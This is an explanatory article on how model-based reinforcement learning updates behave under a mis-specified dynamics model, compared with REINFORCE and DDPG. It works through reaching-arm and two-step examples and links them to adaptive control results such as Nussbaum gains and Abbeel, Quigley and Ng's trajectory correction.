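# How model-based reinforcement learning copes with a wrong dynamics model, compared with model-free policy gradients

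## How policies learn with and without a model of the system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, improves its behaviour by acting and receiving rewards. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns a model that predicts what its actions will do, and it uses those predictions to improve. In model-free reinforcement learning, it learns which actions lead to higher rewards without such a model. A good model saves a great deal of trial and error. But a learned model rarely matches the system exactly, and the system may change after the agent has learned it, for example because a motor wears down or a muscle tires. The harm a wrong model does depends largely on which quantities the agent takes from the model and which it measures on the real system.

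An arm reaching for a target on a table illustrates the basic terms. Before each reach, the agent chooses an action, a, a motor command that it cannot correct once the hand is moving. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, with adjustable parameters φ. The hand lands at a point y, the outcome, while the target is at y*. A reward, r, scores the reach. *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* (Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) uses the negative squared distance for its simplest task, r = −(y* − y)², which is zero for a perfect hit and drops quickly as the miss grows. In that task, the outcome is a linear function of the command, y = wa + c. The hand lands at c if the command is zero, and each further unit of command moves it by w.

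A forward model, or dynamics model, is a learned function that predicts the outcome ŷ of an action. To train it by regression, the agent records the actions it has tried and their actual outcomes y in a replay buffer, and adjusts the model until the squared difference between ŷ and y is small. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, describe a replay buffer of finite size that discards its oldest entries when full and supplies small random batches for learning.

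A ballistic reach of this kind has one action and one reward per trial. Walking or balancing takes many steps, and the right action at each step depends on the state, meaning the current positions and velocities. In these tasks, the forward model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The agent can produce a sequence of states and actions, called a rollout, on the real system or using only the model, by feeding its predictions back in as inputs.

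### The gradient

Many learning methods change the policy in small steps, each in the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. That direction is the policy gradient. For the reaching arm it is a product of three derivatives:

dr/dφ = (dr/dy)(dy/da)(da/dφ)

The last factor, da/dφ, is how much the command changes when a policy parameter changes. The agent can compute it exactly because it knows its own policy. The middle factor, dy/da, is the sensitivity, which is how far and in which direction the hand's landing point moves when the command changes. It is a property of the arm (w, in the straight-line case), and the agent has to learn it from experience. The first factor, dr/dy, is how the reward changes as the landing point moves. For the squared distance it equals 2(y* − y), so it gives both the size and the direction of the miss. With several joints and several coordinates, the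 sensitivity becomes a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, and the product keeps the same form.

A reward alone gives less information than this. If distances are in centimetres, a reward of −4 means that the hand missed by 2 cm, but it could have landed to the left or the right. An agent that uses only rewards has to compare trials to find the direction.

### Estimating the gradient from rewards

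REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, makes these comparisons by deliberate random variation. The agent draws each command from a bell curve whose mean, f, depends on φ and whose spread is σ. Writing π(a) for the probability density of the command it drew, the estimate is

dr/dφ ≈ average over trials of r · d log π(a)/dφ

Expected reward is the integral of π(a)r(a) over all possible commands. Only π depends on φ, and its derivative equals π times the derivative of log π. The gradient is therefore the average of r(a) times the derivative of log π(a) over commands the agent draws, and estimating it doesn't require a model of the arm's mechanics. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to many steps. The log-probability of a rollout is a sum of terms for the starting state, the system's transitions and the agent's choices. Only the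 terms for the agent's choices depend on the policy's parameters, so the gradient contains no derivatives of the unknown transitions.

For the bell curve, d log π(a)/dφ equals (a − f)/σ² times df/dφ. If the command happened to fall above its mean and the reach went well, the mean moves up. When every reward is negative, as with squared distance, the raw formula pushes the mean away from every command tried, though less strongly from the better ones, so the updates give the right direction only on average. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline, b, such as the average reward so far, from each reward. Because a − f averages to zero, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and it makes the individual updates less noisy. The updates are still noisy enough that Gammelli and colleagues list slow convergence among the method's drawbacks.

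DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is also model-free, but it does learn a function to differentiate. This is the critic, Q(a), which estimates the reward to expect after an action. In the reaching task the agent fits it by shrinking (r − Q(a))², and then changes the policy in the direction in which the critic's estimate rises:

dr/dφ ≈ (dQ/da)(da/dφ)

In tasks with many steps, the critic's estimate must also include later rewards. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) defines the critic's training target as the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state and the action the current policy would take there. The agent explores by adding noise to the policy's actions.

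DDPG merges the first two factors of the chain rule into one learned slope, so where the hand landed never enters as a separate quantity. Although DDPG is model-free, its critic can still go out of date. If the arm changes so that the same commands earn different rewards, the critic is wrong until new trials correct it, and old entries in the replay buffer slow the correction.

### Estimating the gradient with a forward model

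Differentiating a forward model gives dŷ/da, which the agent uses in place of the unknown sensitivity dy/da. The agent must still choose between two places to evaluate the error.

In a predicted-outcome update it evaluates the error at the model's prediction:

dr/dφ ≈ (dr/dŷ)(dŷ/da)(da/dφ)

The agent feeds the command into the model, scores the predicted landing point against the target and passes the derivative back through the model to the policy. This requires no real reach, since real outcomes affect the policy only by training the model. Garibbo and colleagues point out that this is the natural way to write the program, because standard deep learning software computes the whole product of derivatives in one backward pass. Dreamer, an agent in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), uses the same approach at much larger scale. It compresses its observations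 into a compact internal state, learns how that state evolves, and trains its policy entirely by backpropagation through imagined rollouts.

In an observed-outcome update the agent makes the reach, looks at where the hand landed, and takes only the sensitivity from the model:

dr/dφ ≈ (dr/dy)(dŷ/da)(da/dφ)

The change only removes one hat, the mark for a predicted value, from the equation, but the programmer now has to compute the error and the model's derivative separately and then multiply them. Garibbo and colleagues call their version MB-DPG, for model-based deterministic policy gradient. The idea is much older. Jordan and Jacobs (1989), in *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, already write the gradient for a controller as the real error multiplied by an estimated Jacobian. Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) named the real error "performance error" and the error computed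 from the model's prediction "predicted performance error".

An algorithm's name is not a reliable guide to which update it uses. Garibbo and colleagues classify the predicted-outcome update as SVG (stochastic value gradients). But *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* (Heess, Wayne and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SVG, evaluates gradients along real trajectories and uses the model only for derivatives, because learned models are often inaccurate. By the definitions above, the original model-based SVG is an observed-outcome update.

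For the straight-line arm, with a learned model ŷ = ŵa + ĉ, the four estimates differ only in what multiplies da/dφ.

| Update | What multiplies da/dφ | What the agent must learn besides the policy | What it measures afresh for the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | (r − b)(a − f)/σ² | Nothing, or a baseline | The reward |
| DDPG | dQ/da | A critic | Nothing directly; each new reward reaches the policy through the critic |
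| Predicted-outcome | 2(y* − ŷ)ŵ | A forward model | Nothing directly; each new outcome reaches the policy through the model |
| Observed-outcome | 2(y* − y)ŵ | A forward model | The outcome |

The methods in both model-based rows assume that the agent knows how reward depends on the outcome. In reaching, the agent knows this because it can see the target, but in other tasks it may have to learn the reward function as well.

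### Planning, and practice on simulated data

Model-based methods also include planning, in which the agent proposes many candidate action sequences, runs each one through the model, and carries out the one with the best predicted reward. In *Model-based reinforcement learning*, Janner (2020) calls the simplest version random shooting, which draws the candidates from a fixed random distribution. Gammelli and colleagues describe a more careful scheme in which the agent keeps several plausible models, averages the predicted reward over them, executes only the first action of the best plan, and then plans again.

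Another approach hands the model's output to a learner that would otherwise be model-free. Sutton's Dyna architecture of 1990 is the classic case, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lays out its loop. After every real step the agent

- updates its estimate of the value of the action it took, using the real reward and the real next state;
- updates the model from the same transition;
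- picks K state-action pairs that it has visited before, asks the model what would follow each of them, and applies the same value update to the answers.

With K = 10, the value estimates receive ten simulated updates for every real one. Sutton allowed from the start for a model that would often be incorrect. He expected simulated experience to be useful anyway because it is so much easier to obtain than real experience.

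Planning relies on predicted outcomes throughout. Dyna uses them only in its simulated updates, while its updates from real experience move the estimates back towards the true values. A planner also searches for the actions that score best in the model, and Gammelli and colleagues explain that this search tends to exploit errors that make an action look better than it is.

### Why use a model at all

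The main reason to use a model is that it reduces the number of trials on the real system, which on a robot use up time and hardware. Recht (2018), in *A Model, You Know What I Mean?*, gives the example of a toy quadrotor control problem with two state variables, linear dynamics, a little noise and rollouts of ten steps. Recht applied random inputs for a single rollout, fitted a linear model by least squares, and computed the best controller as if the fitted model were true. The model was correct to three digits and the controller was nearly optimal. Policy gradient had to find only two numbers, but it needed about 500 rollouts to do as well in the best of ten runs and about 4,000 in the median run. In the worst run, its controller was still unstable after 5,000 rollouts.

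This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of using a model. The true system and the model were both linear, so the fit could be almost perfect, and Recht, who wrote the policy gradient code, jokes that it surely contains a mistake. The advantage remains in harder tasks but is smaller. Janner reports that MBPO (model-based policy optimization), a descendant of Dyna that starts short simulated rollouts from real states, matched the final performance of the best model-free algorithms on simulated control benchmarks, often with a tenth of the data. The simulated arm of Garibbo and colleagues also learned faster with a model than without one.

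A forward model can also be reused if the target moves or the task changes while the arm stays the same, whereas a critic has learned the rewards of the old task. Heess and colleagues expected model-based methods to have their strongest advantage in this setting, where the dynamics are fixed and the reward varies.

### How a model comes to be wrong

A mis-specified model is a forward model that does not match the system. An accurate model can become mis-specified when the system changes, for example when the arm tires, is injured or picks up a load. Training on new data eventually corrects the model, but a large replay buffer full of old reaches slows the correction.

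Biased training data are another cause. If a badly calibrated camera reports every landing point 3 cm too far to the right, the model will learn the same error, and more data from that camera will not help. Garibbo and colleagues made their models inaccurate in a similar way, by adding a constant offset to the outcomes the models learned from. The agent's own behavior can also bias the data. *IADD-TR* (2026), a paper on confounding in model-based learning, warns that a model may learn spurious correlations from the limited experience the agent has collected.

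Jordan and Jacobs had met a version of this problem in 1989, while teaching a controller to balance a pole on a cart. They trained a function, which would now be called a critic, to predict from the state and the action how soon the pole would fall. Because the controller computed the action from the state, the action added no information. The function could therefore have predicted well with arbitrary weights on the action, and its derivative with respect to the action would have been meaningless. In practice, training tended to produce sensible weights, and Jordan and Jacobs encouraged this by using a higher learning rate for the action's connections. Any method that differentiates a learned function faces the same risk, because the function can predict accurately and still have the wrong derivative.

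Finally, the model class may be too simple for the system, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. No amount of data can correct this, and at best the model fits well in the region where the agent has practised.

The form of the error affects learning at least as much as its cause does. Suppose the real arm follows y = 2a + 1, in centimetres.

- A model ŷ = 2a + 4 has a constant offset. Every prediction is 3 cm too far to the right, but the sensitivity is correct.
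- A model ŷ = 0.5a + 1 has a sensitivity of the wrong size. It predicts the right direction of movement and a quarter of the distance.
- A model ŷ = −2a + 1 has a sensitivity of the wrong sign. It predicts that the hand will go left when it will in fact go right.

If the model's predictions are off by a constant amount, the error is wrong in an update that uses the predicted outcome. An update that uses the observed outcome is unaffected because it takes only the slope from the model. A wrong slope affects both updates.

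Some causes of model error produce mainly one form of error, while others produce several. Fatigue mostly shrinks the sensitivity, and a mirror reversal, which reflects the observed outcome about a line, flips its sign. A model class that is too simple can produce all three errors at once in different places. Suppose an arm swings from the shoulder and the outcome is the hand's sideways position. As the angle grows from zero, the hand moves outwards until 90 degrees and then comes back in. A straight line fitted to reaches between 0 and 80 degrees has a slope of the right sign over that range, but it is too shallow near 0 and too steep near 80. Beyond 90 degrees, the slope has the wrong sign.

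## Theory for a single action and the direction of each update

When a task has one action and the arm and the model are both linear, we can calculate exactly how each form of model error affects learning. The hand lands at y = wa + c, the reward is −(y* − y)², and the model is ŷ = ŵa + ĉ. To keep the formulas short, we make the command a itself the policy's only parameter φ, so da/dφ = 1. After each trial, the agent changes the command by η times its estimate of the gradient, where η is a small positive step size. We first assume that the model stays fixed, which is roughly true in the first trials after a change in the arm.

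### Where each update comes to rest

The predicted-outcome update adds 2ηŵ(y* − ŷ) to the command. The predicted landing point moves by ŵ times that amount, so the predicted miss after the update is

y* − ŷ(new) = (1 − 2ηŵ²)(y* − ŷ)

Since ŵ² is positive whatever the sign of ŵ, a small enough step always shrinks the predicted miss, and the command settles where ŷ = y*. At that command, the real miss, y* − y, equals the model's error, ŷ − y. If the model predicts a landing point 3 cm too far to the right, the hand ends up 3 cm to the left of the target, and further practice in the model won't move it.

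The observed-outcome update adds 2ηŵ(y* − y), and the real hand moves by w times that amount:

y* − y(new) = (1 − 2ηwŵ)(y* − y)

The constants c and ĉ have dropped out, so a constant offset in the model has no effect. The miss shrinks to zero if w and ŵ have the same sign and η is smaller than 1/(wŵ). If they have opposite signs, the factor is greater than one and the miss grows with every trial, though more slowly if the step is smaller.

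When ŵ has the right sign but the wrong size, the observed-outcome update still reaches the correct command if the step size is small enough, but at a different speed. Suppose the arm follows y = 2a + 1, the model is ŷ = 0.5a + 1, and the target is at 5 cm. Each observed-outcome step removes a fraction 2η of the miss, compared with 8η under an accurate model, so learning takes about four times as many trials but ends at the correct command, a = 2. The predicted-outcome update ends at a = 8, where the model predicts 5 cm but the hand lands at 17 cm. For the observed-outcome update, a slope that is too large is riskier than one that is too small. With ŵ = 8, the step size must stay below 1/16, instead of 1/4 with an accurate model, or the hand will overshoot by more each time.

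One of the two formulas uses Jordan and Rumelhart's "performance error" (y* − y), and the other uses their "predicted performance error" (y* − ŷ). The performance error is zero only when the hand is on the target. The predicted performance error differs from it by the model's error, so when the model is wrong, it reaches zero at the wrong command.

This assumes that the agent measures y correctly. If one badly calibrated camera supplies both the model's training data and the error, the observed-outcome update stops when the measured error reaches zero, but the hand still misses the target by the camera's bias. Garibbo and colleagues added their artificial offset only to the model's training data, so their observed-outcome method still used the true landing points.

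Control engineers were multiplying measured errors by sensitivities decades before deep learning. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the practice to the "MIT rule" of 1958, which Whitaker and colleagues devised for systems that must follow a commanded output. The rule changes a controller's parameter at a rate of −k·e·∇e, where e is the gap between the actual output and a reference output, ∇e is the sensitivity (the derivative of that gap with respect to the parameter), and k sets the speed. Engineers soon found that the rule could become unstable if too much time passed between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter. Measuring the error therefore doesn't guarantee convergence in a system with delays, though the one-step reach has none.

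A related modern method is feedback-based optimization, in which a controller repeatedly measures a running system, such as a power grid, and adjusts its inputs to improve its operation. Like the observed-outcome update, this method needs no precise model of the system, but it does need an estimate of the sensitivity except in special cases (*Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers*, 2021). *Towards robustness guarantees for feedback-based optimization* (Colombino, Simpson-Porco and Bernstein, 2019) presents numerical tests that can guarantee convergence despite disturbances and an uncertain model. For the one-number reach, such a test reduces to checking the sign of wŵ and the size of η.

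### A worked example

Suppose the arm used to follow y = a + 0.5 and the agent had learned this exactly. The arm then changes to y = a, so the agent's model is stale. The target is at 1, so the best command was 0.5 and is now 1. The agent is trying 0.7.

The model predicts a landing point of 1.2, beyond the target. The predicted-outcome gradient is 2(1 − 1.2) × 1 = −0.4, so the agent lowers the command, although the real hand lands short of the target. With η = 0.1, the command goes from 0.7 to 0.66 and then to 0.628, and it settles at 0.5, where the real hand misses by 0.5. The observed-outcome gradient is 2(1 − 0.7) × 1 = +0.6, so the command rises from 0.7 to 0.76 and then to 0.808, and each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the target.

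The predicted-outcome update goes the wrong way only for commands between 0.5, which is best under the stale model, and 1, which is best on the real arm. If the agent had started from a command of 0.2, both updates would have raised it, and from 1.5 both would have lowered it. An agent with a slightly wrong model can therefore learn quickly at first, then stop improving or even get worse as it gets close to the target.

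### What REINFORCE pays for having no model

When REINFORCE draws commands with mean f and standard deviation σ, the expected reward on the new arm is −(1 − f)² − σ². The gradient of this reward with respect to f is 2(1 − f), which is +0.6 at f = 0.7. REINFORCE's gradient estimates average exactly this value.

Individual estimates are much less reliable. Let σ be 0.1 and write the drawn command as 0.7 + 0.1z, where z is a standard normal random number. Without a baseline, one trial gives the estimate

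−(0.3 − 0.1z)² · z/0.1

The estimate's standard deviation is about 1.5, two and a half times the true gradient. Since the reward is never positive, the estimate has the opposite sign to z, so half of all single updates go the wrong way.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the estimate vary much less. If the baseline is −0.09, the reward for the command 0.7 without noise, the estimate becomes z²(0.6 − 0.1z) and its standard deviation falls to 0.93. The estimate is negative only when z is greater than 6, so practically every update goes in the right direction, though the sizes still vary a lot. After the arm changes, the old baseline will be wrong, which adds noise until the agent has learned a new one.

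To estimate the gradient with a standard error of 0.06, a tenth of the gradient's value, REINFORCE needs about 240 trials with this baseline. An observed-outcome agent that explores with the same noise needs about 11, because its single-trial estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2. The gap widens as the number of commands grows. For small exploration noise and an ideal baseline, the scatter of a single REINFORCE estimate is √(n + 1) times the length of the gradient, where n is the number of commands. This factor is 1.4 for one command and about 14 for the 200 command values in one reach of the more realistic simulated arm in Garibbo and colleagues' experiments.

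### A critic can be as stale as a model

In the same example, a DDPG critic that had learned the old rewards perfectly would be Q(a) = −(0.5 − a)². This is the reward that the stale forward model predicts, so the critic's slope at 0.7 is also −0.4. Until new data arrive, DDPG and the predicted-outcome update are wrong in the same way.

New trials then start to replace old ones in the replay buffer. Suppose that a share p of the buffer comes from after the change, and that the old and new trials used the same commands. The critic that minimizes the squared error predicts, for each command, the weighted average of the old and new rewards:

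Q(a) = −(1 − p)(0.5 − a)² − p(1 − a)²

A quadratic critic, which Garibbo and colleagues used for their simplest task, can represent this average exactly. Its slope at 0.7 is −0.4(1 − p) + 0.6p, or p − 0.4.

A forward model refitted to the same buffer averages the old and new landing points, so it predicts ŷ = a + 0.5(1 − p). The predicted-outcome gradient at 0.7 is then 2(1 − 0.7 − 0.5(1 − p)), which is also p − 0.4. Both methods update in the right direction only once more than 40% of the buffer is new, which takes just over 400 reaches with a full buffer of 1,000. Even then, both move toward a command of 0.5 + 0.5p, so they reach the target only when the last old trial has left the buffer. The observed-outcome update is +0.6 throughout, because the slope is the same in the old and new data.

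In this example, being model-free does not protect DDPG from a change in the arm. REINFORCE and the observed-outcome update are protected because both measure something on the new arm at every update. DDPG has an advantage when the system stays the same and only the forward model is wrong, for instance because someone trained it on biased landing points. DDPG's critic learns from real rewards, so that bias does not affect it.

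### Accurate predictions with the wrong slope

A straight-line model that predicts well over a range of commands must also have nearly the right slope, but a flexible model such as a neural network can predict well and still have the wrong slope. *BlinkMimic* (2026), a paper on training humanoid robots to follow recorded motions, illustrates this by adding a ripple ε sin(z/ε²) to a correct function of z. The prediction is then never off by more than ε, but the derivative can be off by as much as 1/ε.

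With ε = 0.1 and a true slope of 1, a model could predict every landing point to within 0.1 and still have slopes between −9 and 11. The slope would have the wrong sign at almost half of all commands. Real training rarely produces such an extreme ripple, but low prediction error alone does not show that an observed-outcome update is safe.

The pole-balancing critic of Jordan and Jacobs ran this risk because it learned only from commands that the controller chose. In *Fast Learning with Predictive Forward Models*, Brody describes how a wrong slope could persist as the controller moved to a new command and the critic adjusted just enough to predict correctly there. Brody saw networks drift in this way until the slope was zero and learning stopped, far from a good solution. Adding random noise to the commands gives the critic the comparisons it needs but makes the future harder to predict.

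To fix this, Brody trained a separate forward model of the cart and pole on examples from the whole range of states and commands, and passed the critic's derivative back through it. Eight of eleven networks learned to balance the pole, most within 100 to 300 failures, compared with 5,000 to 30,000 for the original design. The other three never learned. Training the forward model first took 200 seconds of simulated time, compared with about 400 for the whole system, so the method still saved time. But examples from the whole state space are much harder to collect on a real machine than in a simulation, where it is easy.

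### When the sensitivity changes sign

In the examples so far, the model's slope had the right sign. A mirror reversal makes that sign wrong. Before the reversal, the arm follows y = a and the model ŷ = a is accurate, with the target still at 1. Reflecting the observed outcome about the line y = 1, which runs through the target, changes the relation to y = 2 − a. The command 0.7 used to land the hand at 0.7 and now appears to land it at 1.3.

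The distance to the target is the same as before, so the rewards have not changed and the best command is still 1. At a command of 0.7, REINFORCE's update still averages +0.6, and DDPG's critic is still correct and also gives +0.6. The stale model still predicts 0.7, so the predicted-outcome gradient is again 2(1 − 0.7) × 1 = +0.6. The observed-outcome update combines the new error with the old slope, which gives 2(1 − 1.3) × 1 = −0.6. With η = 0.1, this update increases the miss by a fifth on every trial until the model's slope changes sign.

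The predicted-outcome update succeeds here because of where the mirror is. If the outcome is instead reflected about zero, so that y = −a, the best command is −1, and a command of 0.7 lands the hand at −0.7. The true gradient is then 2(1 + 0.7) × (−1) = −3.4, and REINFORCE's estimates average exactly this. The predicted-outcome gradient is still +0.6, which moves the command toward 1, where the real hand misses by 2. The observed-outcome gradient is +3.4, which has the right size but the wrong sign. DDPG's old critic also gives +0.6. Only REINFORCE moves the command in the right direction on average from the first trial, although its estimates are very noisy at this distance from the target, with a standard deviation of about 29 under the old baseline of −0.09 and 4.8 once the baseline has caught up.

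Garibbo and colleagues simulated the first case, in which the mirror line passes through the target. A method that keeps improving after such a reversal may therefore have ignored it rather than coped with it.

**Refitting after a reversal.** One might expect the predicted-outcome update to fail in the first case once the model begins to learn the mirrored outcomes. Suppose again that a share p of the buffer is new and that old and new trials used the same commands. The fitted line is

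ŷ = (1 − p)a + p(2 − a) = (1 − 2p)a + 2p

Its slope is ŵ = 1 − 2p, and the predicted miss, 1 − ŷ, works out as ŵ(1 − a). The gradient is therefore

2(1 − ŷ)ŵ = 2ŵ²(1 − a)

The slope appears twice, once in the predicted miss and once as the sensitivity, so its sign cancels. The old and new lines cross at the target, so every mixture of them also passes through it. The update moves the command towards 1 except when p is one half, where the update is zero. It slows down as p approaches one half and speeds up again beyond it.

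This cancellation requires the model's height and slope to change together. If the recent reaches all used commands very close to 0.7, the data would constrain the landing point well but the slope poorly. A model could then learn to predict 1.3 at that command while keeping its old slope of 1. Its predicted-outcome gradient would be −0.6, the same wrong value that the observed-outcome update gives.

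With the refitted model, the observed-outcome gradient is −0.6(1 − 2p), which turns positive once more than half of the buffer is new. When the mirror line is at zero, the observed-outcome and predicted-outcome updates both recover only once p exceeds one half. DDPG recovers sooner in that case because the new rewards are so much worse that a few of them outweigh many old ones. Its slope at 0.7 is 0.6(1 − p) − 3.4p, or 0.6 − 4p, which has the right sign once p exceeds 0.15. The critic and forward model matched exactly in the earlier example because only the offset had changed.

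### Controlling a system whose direction is unknown

The observed-outcome update tolerates almost any error except a wrong sign, and designers of adaptive controllers long relied on the same piece of knowledge. Adaptive control is the branch of engineering that adjusts a controller while the system is running. Logemann and Townley (1997) list its four "classical" assumptions for linear systems:

- the designer knows an upper limit on the system's order, meaning the number of internal state variables;
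- the designer knows the relative degree, which is how many times one must differentiate the output before the input appears;
- the system is minimum phase, which roughly means that holding the output steady cannot make some hidden part of the system run away;
- the designer knows the sign of the high-frequency gain, which is the direction in which a sudden push on the input first drives the output.

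In the reaching task, the high-frequency gain is w. *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* (Werbos, 1998) illustrates the danger of using the wrong sign with a fisherman who must meet a monthly quota from a lake. After a small die-off the catch falls short, so the fisherman fishes harder. This meets the quota for a month but leaves fewer fish to breed, so the fisherman has to fish harder each month until the lake is empty. More fishing raises the catch now but lowers it later, so a rule based only on the next month's catch uses the wrong sign.

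In the early 1980s Stephen Morse asked which of the classical assumptions were really necessary, and conjectured that no simple adaptive controller could do without the sign. Roger Nussbaum disproved this in *Some remarks on a conjecture in parameter adaptive control* (1983). Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, set out the simplest version. The state x changes at the rate ax + bu, where u is the control, and the controller knows neither a nor the sign of b. The task is to bring x to zero. The solution is

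u = N(k)x, where k grows at the rate x², and for example N(k) = k sin √k

As k grows, the gain N(k) alternates between positive and negative values in ever larger swings. While the gain has the wrong sign, x grows, which makes k grow faster, and the gain soon changes sign. Eventually the gain has the right sign and is large enough to drive x to zero. Then k stops growing and the gain stays fixed. The controller finds the right direction by trying both with increasing force, without ever estimating b.

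This kind of control can push the system to extreme values. In *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, Fu and Barmish (1986) simulated a related controller, by Mårtensson, on a one-variable system that started at x = 1. The output peaked at 300,000 before it settled. They also showed that small but persistent measurement noise can keep k growing forever and destabilize a Nussbaum-type controller. Brogliato (1992) names violent transient behaviour as the main drawback of these schemes. Performance can also be poor if the sign keeps changing, according to *Hybrid Minimum-Seeking in Synergistic Lyapunov Functions* (2024). Nussbaum proved that control without knowing the sign is possible in principle, but not that it is safe for a physical system such as a robot arm.

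Fu and Barmish avoided the huge excursions by making a stronger assumption, that the designer can put bounds on the possible systems. A finite list of fixed controllers is then enough. The machine tries each in turn and moves on if the output does not shrink quickly enough. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a related method by Narendra and Balakrishnan (1997) for systems whose parameters change suddenly. It runs several models side by side and switches to the one with the smallest prediction error. A reaching agent could use this method to handle a mirror reversal by keeping one model of each sign. Without noise, two reaches with different commands are enough to show which way the hand now moves, whereas a single model trained on a large buffer of old and new data cannot show this until half of the buffer is new.

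Werbos points out that a single gain can only be positive or negative, but with several inputs and outputs, the matrix of gains can be wrong in infinitely many directions. He adds that Nussbaum's method does not seem to extend to this case in a serious way. The one-step formula for the observed-outcome update still holds with matrices in place of w and ŵ. If the real hand moves in a direction rotated from the one the model predicts, small steps still reduce the miss as long as the angle is below 90 degrees. With a rotation of 30 degrees, the hand approaches the target along a curve. With a mirror reversal in two dimensions, one coordinate converges while the other diverges.

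A smaller error can also flip the sign of the estimated sensitivity where the true sensitivity is close to zero. *Sensitivity of Online Feedback Optimization to time-varying parameters* (2025) gives an example from gas lift, in which operators inject gas into oil wells to raise production. When one well reached the peak of its production curve, the derivative of output with respect to injected gas came close to zero. Near such a peak, a slightly wrong estimate can point the update the wrong way. This usually does little harm, because a small change in the input there hardly alters the output.

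Extremum seeking, a method from control engineering, also resembles REINFORCE. It adds a fast oscillation to the input and uses the measured response to find out which direction is better. *Extremum Seeking Nonovershooting Control of Strict-Feedback Systems Under Unknown Control Direction* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to follow a reference signal from below with an overshoot that the designer can make as small as desired. The unknown gain g appears only as g² in the averaged equations, so its sign does not matter. REINFORCE has the same property in the reaching task. On average it multiplies the miss by 1 − 2ηw², because the true gradient contributes one factor of w and the real arm contributes the other. The observed-outcome update has wŵ in place of w², so it can diverge when the model has the wrong sign. Lu and colleagues assume that g stays away from zero, and their method needs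 a fast oscillation on the input, which a single ballistic reach does not allow. REINFORCE instead spreads its variations over many reaches.

The table shows where each method ends up if the arm has changed and neither the model nor the critic has yet learned from new data. It assumes small steps and correct measurements.

| Method | Constant offset | Sensitivity of the wrong size | Sign reversed, mirror line through the target | Sign reversed, mirror line elsewhere |
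|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted-outcome | Misses by the offset | Misses by the model's error at the final command | Reaches the target | Settles at the old best command and misses |
| Observed-outcome | Reaches the target | Reaches the target, at a different speed | Diverges | Diverges |
| DDPG | Settles at the old best command and misses | Settles at the old best command and misses | Reaches the target, because the rewards are unchanged | Settles at the old best command and misses |
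| REINFORCE | Reaches the target on average, with noisy updates | Reaches the target on average, with noisy updates | Reaches the target on average, with noisy updates | Reaches the target on average, with very noisy updates at first |

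## Theory for sequences of actions and how model error enters the gradient

When a task takes several steps, each action changes the state in which the agent chooses the next one. The policy gradient then contains a chain of sensitivities, one for every step between an action and the reward it influences, and a mis-specified model can get any of them wrong. *Using Inaccurate Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel, Quigley and Ng, 2006) extends the observed-outcome update to whole sequences of actions, so that an agent can still learn from such a model if it also makes a small number of real trials.

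### Two sources of error in the gradient

Let s₀, s₁, …, s_T be the states that the real system visits, J the total reward, and θ the policy's parameters. The true gradient is

dJ/dθ = sum over t of (dr/ds_t)(ds_t/dθ)

The factor ds_t/dθ is the rate at which the state at step t changes with the policy parameters θ. It includes the effects of all earlier actions, so it contains products of many one-step sensitivities.

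An agent that relies only on its model runs the policy in the model to get predicted states ŝ₁, …, ŝ_T, and computes the same sum from them. The lecture notes *Iterative Learning Control*, which restate the analysis, give two reasons why the result differs from the true gradient: the model's derivatives are wrong, and the agent evaluates them, along with the derivative of the reward, on a path the system does not follow.

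Predicting the wrong path does harm even if the model's equations are nearly perfect. For the arm that swings from the shoulder, the sensitivity changes sign at 90 degrees. If earlier errors lead the agent to predict 80 degrees when the arm is at 100, the agent gets the sign wrong, even if its model contains the exact curve.

Abbeel and colleagues remove this error with a correction for each time step. The agent carries out its policy on the real system and records the states s_t and actions a_t. It then adds to the model's prediction at step t whatever the model missed there:

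f̂_t(s, a) = f̂(s, a) + [s_{t+1} − f̂(s_t, a_t)]

The term in square brackets is a constant for each time step, so it leaves the model's derivatives unchanged. But if the agent runs the same policy in the corrected model, it reproduces the recorded path exactly. Backpropagation therefore uses the model's derivatives at states that the system really visited. After each change to the policy, the agent makes another real trial and computes new corrections. For a single reach, the correction replaces the predicted landing point with the observed one.

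### A two-step example

Suppose the state follows s′ = As + Ba, with A = B = 1, and the policy is a = θs. The system starts at s₀ = 1, takes two steps and earns the reward −s₂². Each step multiplies the state by 1 + θ, so the best parameter is θ = −1, which brings the state to zero in one step. The agent uses θ = −1.2, so the real states are s₁ = −0.2 and s₂ = 0.04.

A change in θ affects s₂ through both actions. The first action changes s₁, which carries over into s₂, and the second action changes s₂ directly:

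ds₂/dθ = (A + Bθ)Bs₀ + Bs₁ = −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4

The derivative of the reward is −2s₂ = −0.08, so the true gradient is +0.032 and the agent should raise θ.

If the agent's model has the correct B but Â = 1.3, it predicts s₁ = 0.1 and s₂ = 0.01. On this predicted path, the reward's derivative is −0.02 and ds₂/dθ is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the gradient is −0.004, which has the wrong sign. On the observed path, the reward's derivative is the true −0.08 and ds₂/dθ is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the gradient is +0.008, which has the right sign but is a quarter of the true value.

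The agent needs to measure the intermediate states as well as the final one, because they determine how strongly the later actions respond to θ. If it measured only the final state, it would combine the real −0.08 with the model's prediction for s₁ and get −0.08 × 0.2 = −0.016.

With Â = 1.5, the gradient has the wrong sign on both paths, at −0.108 on the predicted path and −0.008 on the observed one. At θ = −1.2, the sign is right only if Â is below 1.2 on the predicted path or below 1.4 on the observed path. Observing the real states therefore doubles how far Â can exceed A before the gradient has the wrong sign, from 0.2 to 0.4.

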